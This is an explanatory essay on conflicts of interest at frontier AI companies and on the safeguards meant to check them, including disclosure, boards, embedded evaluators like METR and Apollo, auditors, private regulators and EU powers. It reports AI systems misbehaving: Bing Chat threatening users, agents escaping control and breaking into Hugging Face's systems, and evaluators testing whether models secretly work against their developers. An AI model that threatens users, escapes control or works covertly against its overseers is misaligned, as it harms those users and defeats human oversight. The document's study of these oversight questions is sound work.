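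OpenAI's delayed stock market listing, which Altman attributed to safety concerns, is even harder to interpret. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) offers other possible reasons, including price competition from Chinese models, doubts about OpenAI's revenue projections and the threat of lawsuits over its agents. Several of these could be true at once.

### Promises broken and kept

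In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

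Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, so he may have had an interest in criticising OpenAI. But his account matched what others told Fortune, and Altman agreed with him that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The promise was also vague, and a company can break a vague promise for a long time before anyone can prove it. According to Fortune, the team never learned whether it would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

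Companies have also published safety reports late. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a report, and said the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. When a report is late, people are already using the model by the time outsiders can look for problems in the tests.

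A company can also disclose accidents late. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An organisation that does not know about a breach cannot check what it has lost or fix the weakness, so even a full admission is less useful if it comes late.

The companies have kept other promises. Anthropic, for example, applied its stricter safeguards before it was sure it had to, and it published the sabotage reports it had promised. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By late October, Anthropic had agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic wants its employees to keep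 some secrets, such as the design of its models. OpenAI had run its pilot with METR and Redwood, but METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026 raises further doubts about its openness. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues that new designs could make AI systems harder to understand, and they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside oversight.

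Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI suspected them of leaking its secret model designs to an outside safety researcher, and Korbak said the company told him he had communicated through "unsanctioned channels". Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their designs, but if the same rule covers trade secrets and evidence of danger, outsiders will hear less about both.

The promises companies kept were mostly specific, such as publishing a named report or applying a listed safeguard. OpenAI's computing pledge had no yearly amount and nobody outside the company to check it. These few cases don't establish a rule, but they give officials a reason to ask for dates, amounts and someone who can verify them. Companies can still drop even specific promises from their policies, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

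### When demands for evidence become a reason to wait

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that responding to unreliable company testimony by regulating only on solid evidence can make the problem worse, because companies control much of the evidence. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

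The existing evidence is also biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence that a shuttle is safe, because one with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about once in twenty attempts.

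Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as release a certain model. Process rules govern how it works, for instance by requiring it to register models, assess risks or report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, they found that the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had only one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since required some of the others, including incident reports.

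They add that companies may avoid writing down dangers at all unless the law requires it. If an engineer emails her manager about a flaw, the email can later become evidence against the company in court. A law that makes every developer document its risks removes that temptation, but it could also encourage reports from which lawyers have removed most of the useful information.

They are most critical of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics. It says evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not list. Joelle Pineau was a vice-president at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company that AI rules might affect.

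The article should have listed these ties, since readers rely on academics' judgement partly because they believe it is independent. But Casper and colleagues' phrase "conveniently hidden" is too strong for jobs and companies that were public knowledge. The ties also aren't evidence of whether the argument is correct. The article set a high standard only for far-reaching policies, and it also called for incident reporting and outside testing. Its writers and their critics disagreed less about process rules than the dispute suggests.

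In October 2024, before Casper and colleagues published their criticism, the article's website added a note that several of the academics had unlisted affiliations and were giving personal views. The note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them. Li later co-led the expert group that advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani helped write its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says good policy should use predictions and historical cases as well as harms already observed, a position that is hard to describe as a demand to wait for proof.

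Casper and colleagues also compare AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers denied for decades that their product was dangerous. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison fits some opponents of regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants no new rules until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to existing computer systems. His firm would profit from the delay. The comparison fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they say publicly and often that their products may be dangerous. Their requests for delay have concerned particular bills.

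Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat in the House of Representatives whom Casper and colleagues criticise, opposed SB 1047 partly because she saw little evidence of catastrophic harm. In October 2026 she and two colleagues sought evidence from Anthropic and four other companies, asking them to list the times their models had escaped control or got past safeguards. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that they also asked to be told of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. The companies had no new legal duty to comply with these requests.

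### The critics' own interests

Critics of AI companies have interests too. Tran and colleagues use the term "issue advocate" for an expert who supports a particular policy and presents evidence that narrows the options. Campaign groups fit that description as much as companies do.

Money is the easiest interest to trace when donors are public. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters at outlets including the Guardian. Wilcox also says that a public relations firm was seeking interviews for Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic. Readers should know both facts if they are true. But a grant does not show that a story is wrong, and Coxon gave up valuable shares even if he had help with publicity.

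Wilcox's claims deserve the same scrutiny. He wrote an opinion article for a conservative outlet and calls the philosophy behind some AI safety work "bizarre" and "left-wing". His argument that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt developers of open models can be judged on its merits, whatever his politics. But his claims about who paid whom rest on his word, so a careful reader would look for a second source.

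Companies have an interest in criticizing their rivals. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible and reckless. Their interest hardly mattered, because anyone could confirm that the report was missing. It would have mattered much more if they had claimed to know that Grok 4 was dangerous.

Some critics' reputations depend on a particular view of AI. Researchers at MIRI, for instance, would find it awkward to conclude that the danger from superintelligent AI was small. Gary Marcus has long argued that today's AI methods are overrated, and he sells subscriptions to a newsletter in which he often makes that case. He calls the incidents involving escaped agents "really just bad software". He may be right about the cause, but software that gets into other organisations' systems is still dangerous, and he expects it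 to create legal liability.

Critics can also make statements against interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53, even though OpenAI's subpoena had given him good reason to distrust the company and his group gains attention by opposing large AI companies. His support is better evidence that the proposal was good than praise from OpenAI's own staff would be.

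## What safeguards could limit the conflict of interest?

A safeguard works best when the company with the conflict of interest does not control it. A frontier company can disclose its interests, set up a board with power over its managers, or invite outside evaluators, but it keeps some influence over all of these. It has less influence over an auditor whom someone else assigns and pays, or over a public authority with the legal power to demand evidence. In the United States, frontier companies mostly answer to boards they designed and evaluators they chose.

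### Disclosure

Birhane and colleagues want people who help write AI rules to declare their conflicts of interest. They want major conferences and journals to require the same for research on AI's social effects. Medical journals have long asked for such declarations, and since 2013 American drug and device makers have had to report their payments to doctors, which appear in a public database. But experiments suggest that readers find it hard to use this information well.

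In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug studies. The odds that the doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the study as when a government agency had. They discounted well-designed industry-funded studies as well as poorly designed ones. In a 2019 trial at an emergency-medicine journal, however, reviewers who saw authors' declared interests rated papers about the same as reviewers who did not.

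Disclosure can also make the advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know of this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase, so their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know.

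A senator who hears an AI company disclose its commercial interest still doesn't know how far to discount its testimony. Disclosure is more useful to people with time to look for patterns, such as journalists who trace donations. The United States could help them by publishing lists of officials' meetings with companies, as the EU does, although these lists would not show what wording a company had asked for.

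### Oversight bodies inside the companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the board but does not run the business. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could either preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

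The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, so a decision that protected the public could leave the foundation with less money for charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has reduced this overlap a little. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

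In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Many of these employees and investors had money at stake. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive may achieve little if employees and investors want him back. It does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the directors had acted over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. Anthropic's trust has faced no comparable public test.

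Few people have the expertise to oversee these companies. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and worked at the US AI Safety Institute. His experience is a good reason to want him on the board. It also illustrates that companies, evaluators and governments recruit from the same small group.

Employees often learn of problems before directors do. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. In the EU, whistleblower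 rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

SB 53's list does not include outside evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the two researchers are right, the law might still not have protected them.

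### Evaluators who work inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 would have continuing access similar to an employee's. Their first task would be to verify that the company kept its safety commitments. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, does not specify how to carry out the reviews.

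Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to carry out its pledge. In October it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to most of the internal systems its own risk assessors use. It withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, though METR can publicly dispute those redactions. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

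Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Evaluators had meanwhile published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that set out their minimum conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

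On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey.

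The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfil the White House accord, which may be true because the accord asks for much less than Altman promised.

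### What the evaluators have found

METR has been willing to criticise its hosts. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the report understated how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider without access to Anthropic's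 internal data could hardly have found this.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could increase the danger by helping other developers go faster. The safety reason is plausible, but it also lets Anthropic withhold the information its competitors would most like to have.

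The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which helps only if METR is independent. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify a financial auditor. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

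METR's critical reviews are evidence against the first of those objections, but not the last. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their final visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Both groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redacting the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about deterring invitations.

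Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison describes the access well, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot make them leave.

Even an independent evaluator with full access has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much outside the test setting. For now, evaluators can probably determine more reliably whether a company kept its promises than whether its model is safe.

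### Who chooses and pays the checker

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned home loans into securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded those securities. A strict agency could lose the work to a more generous one. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. House prices fell much further than the agencies had expected, so the fees do not explain every mistake, but they gave the agencies little reason to question their models.

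An auditor that sells other services to the same client has a second reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, might not meet that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The evaluators' open letter opposes significant commercial ties of this kind. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also asks that evaluators neither hold shares in the company they evaluate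 nor depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it benefits when its own customers trust Claude.

A field experiment in India suggests that the accuracy of auditors' reports depends heavily on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 of these factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

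| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who controls what it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agency before 2008 | The bank | The bank | The agency, but the bank could go to a rival |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
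| Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The auditor, with repeat measurements |

AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because an inspector can measure smoke again the next day, whereas two experts may disagree about what a model's behaviour means. Random assignment would also need a larger pool of AI evaluators than exists now.

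The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) suggests using securities law instead. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, managers assess the company's controls over its financial reporting, and at many companies an independent auditor verifies them. A similar rule could cover a company's controls on its AI agents. This would suit Anthropic now that it has public shareholders. However, shareholders mainly need protection from harms that reduce the share price, and an AI accident can hurt people who own no shares.

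California has considered two other approaches. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year. A 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. The bill would help expose bad auditors, but it would not stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the results AI companies must achieve and let private regulators compete to work out how. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, which the government would license and oversee. If a government set a maximum accident rate for delivery drones, for example, one private regulator might rely on inspections and another on continuous monitoring. Jack Clark was working at OpenAI when he and the legal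 scholar Gillian Hadfield made the proposal, and he later co-founded Anthropic.

The case for the model is that governments move slowly and lack money and specialists, while private regulators could attract both. The model also differs from self-regulation because elected governments would set the goals. Clark and Hadfield objected that self-regulation leaves most of the power with "commercial entities with a conflict of interest", which included Clark's employer.

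But companies would still choose and pay their regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss this danger, citing credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. US aviation officials had let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's certification work, and two crashes killed 346 people. Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about Europe's private certification of medical devices, but that system has also failed badly. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a private German body certified its quality controls.

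Frontier AI would be an especially difficult market for private regulators. If the market had only five customers of similar size, a regulator that served them all would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. The government would also need to know whether each regulator was doing its job. This would be harder for frontier AI than for drones, because the government can count drone accidents but has no AI catastrophes to count.

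Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. When he published the proposal in 2025, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promoted this approach. California's SB 813, as introduced that year, followed a similar design.

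Legal protection gives companies a reason to accept oversight voluntarily. But it also removes another check when the private body makes a mistake, since a victim of misuse might be unable to recover damages from the developer. In 2024, Anthropic was willing to accept some liability for its users' crimes, so the exchange may offer companies more protection than they need.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, says the company's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. If developers could choose the evaluator, they would have some influence over the evidence the government needed to stop them. Cimino says Anthropic wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Zvi quotes Cimino's explanation of the court process in *Anthropic Does Not Understand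 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers the bill far too weak.

### Keeping companies away from the decision

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes further than any proposal for outside audits. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings public and to reject laws the industry has drafted. Governments apply the article unevenly. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and some countries that ratified it, including China, own tobacco companies.

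Birhane and colleagues draw on research about tobacco to recommend separating public from private interests, setting binding rules for contact between officials and companies, and protecting academic research from industry influence. They admit that campaigns against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often fallen short. Wei and colleagues prefer milder measures, such as independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules for officials and better access for civil society.

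A strict ban on contact between officials and companies would suit AI badly. The tobacco guidelines assume that the industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled, because cigarettes harm people even when used as intended. Most governments, however, want hospitals and schools to benefit from AI, and they need information that only the companies have. For example, an official who refused to speak to OpenAI could not have asked it how its agents got into Hugging Face.

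Governments could let companies give evidence without letting them write the rules. For example, the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice could have offered campaign groups the same workshops as companies and published any wording the companies suggested. They would still have had the companies' technical knowledge.

Governments could also make officials wait before they join a company they have regulated. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But people with the right skills might then avoid government work, since AI companies offer many of the other jobs in the field.

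### Public testing and legal powers

Officials can stay independent of companies more easily if they have their own experts. Britain's and America's testing institutes employ such experts but need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet given the British institute that access. Later in 2024, both institutes tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so the voluntary system can work. But an institute that publishes results that embarrass a company has to consider whether the company will cooperate next time.

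A levy on AI companies could pay for public testing. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992, and they cannot choose their reviewer. The fees helped the regulator hire staff and work faster. But the regulator negotiates the fees with the industry every five years, and critics say this gives it a reason to keep drug companies satisfied. A levy set by legislators alone would reduce that problem.

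The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body described here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, inspect a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion if a full year's revenue matched the pace of its latest reported quarter.

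The Commission also has a conflict of interest, because it wants AI companies to invest in Europe. Its powers mainly cover models that companies offer on the European market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, even though a research model caused OpenAI's September pause and automated research is the risk METR was examining at Anthropic.
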